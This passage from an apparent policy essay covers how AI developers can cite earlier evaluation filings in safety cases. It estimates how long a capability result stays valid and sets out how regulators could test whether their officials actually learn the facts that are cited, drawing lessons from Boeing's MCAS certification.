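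The simplest solution is for the developer to send each authority its own copy. If it would rather cite a report that another authority holds, it could give that authority signed permission to release it, much as a drug ingredient supplier authorises the FDA to consult its master file. The citation should name the authority that holds the report and include the permission, because an official who has to negotiate for access may decide without reading the report.

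### How long a cited result stays useful

The assessment of MCAS was out of date by the time the FAA certified the aircraft, and AI evaluations can go out of date faster. A regulator can roughly estimate how long a reassuring result will stay valid from how far the tested model was below the red line and how quickly models are improving. If a capability doubles every *d* months, and the tested model was a factor of *k* below the red line, successors on the same trend will reach the line after *d* × log₂(*k*) months.

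For example, a developer might set its red line at cyberattacks that would take a skilled person eight hours. Its March model can manage attacks that would take two hours, so *k* is four. If that length doubles every four months, the developer's models will reach the line in eight months, around November. A safety case filed in September could still cite the March result, but the models would be only two months from the line.

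| How far the tested model was below the red line | Time until successors reach it, if the capability doubles every four months |
|---|---|
| A factor of 1.5 | 2.3 months |
| A factor of 2 | 4 months |
| A factor of 4 | 8 months |
| A factor of 8 | 12 months |

On the same assumption, a result has to be below the line by a factor of nearly three to last the six months between routine updates to a Model Report. These figures are only a guide, because capabilities improve at different speeds and a single training run can produce a jump that no trend predicted. A model whose weights stay the same can still improve through better prompts and tools, but usually more slowly. A regulator can use the formula to decide when to doubt an old result, but not to show that a newer model is safe.

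### When a citation is as good as a repetition

The peer review experiment suggests that repeating a fact doesn't guarantee anyone will notice it, so a citation doesn't need to guarantee this either. A citation is as good as a repetition if the official making the decision is at least as likely to learn the fact from it, in a form that is still true, and can check it just as easily. The cases suggest five conditions for this.

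| Condition | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The deciding official may lawfully open the earlier filing and can do so quickly | The agency holds the fact, but the official can't use it |
| The citation leads to an exact passage in a fixed version | The official finds the wrong passage, or gives up |
| The new filing states the result beside the claim it affects | The official doesn't realise that the earlier filing matters |
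| The developer says what has changed since and why the result still applies | The official relies on an accurate account of an older system |
| The earlier filing contains the full evidence, including any unfavourable results | The official finds only a summary, as the FAA did with Boeing's hazard assessment |

The third condition probably matters most. If officials notice 60% of the important facts written out in a filing, but open only half of the citations and read the cited passages with the same care, they will learn 30% of the facts behind bare citations. Adding a sentence that states the result could restore most of the loss, because officials could learn the main point without opening the earlier filing. These percentages are invented, but officials will always learn a smaller share of the facts behind bare citations than of those written out, unless they open every citation or read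 cited passages more carefully than the rest.

Citing a short result in a way that meets all five conditions takes nearly as much work as repeating it, so a developer might as well repeat it. For a 200-page evaluation, however, a paragraph with an exact reference saves the reviewer a great deal of reading. The conditions can also be looser for facts that do not bear on the safety argument, such as the company's address, because little harm follows if an official misses one.

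Boeing could have met the third and fourth conditions by writing a few sentences to the training group. It needed to state that MCAS now worked at almost any speed and that this replaced what it had told the group in 2015, and to point to the current technical description. The group could then have asked the airworthiness staff for the rest.

### Measuring what officials know

A regulator can test whether its officials learn as much when a safety case cites an earlier filing as when it repeats the information. After each decision, it could ask the officials involved about a sample of important facts from the developer's filings, some repeated in the safety case and some only cited. Developers will tend to repeat the facts they consider most important, so for a fair comparison the regulator should choose at random which facts the developer repeats and which it cites.

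The regulator would need about 80 facts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 60% in the share of facts that officials know. It would need more if it asked the same few people many questions, because one careless reader could account for most of the misses. It should also give officials any facts they missed before a decision takes effect, so that the experiment doesn't make an unsafe release more likely.

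The regulator could also copy the peer review experiment by planting errors in a practice filing and counting how many its reviewers find. A useful error would be a citation to a test of the wrong model version. If the reviewers usually miss it, the regulator could have software check version numbers before a person reads the filing.

A regulator could use electronic records to measure how often its officials open cited documents and how long they wait for access. Officials may open a document without understanding it, but if nobody opened a reference on which the safety argument depended, the regulator would know that nobody had checked it. To check whether cited results are still accurate, the regulator could rerun the tests behind a random sample of them on the current model. If 30 reruns all supported the original conclusions, it could be 95% confident that fewer than one in ten of the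 cited results were out of date.
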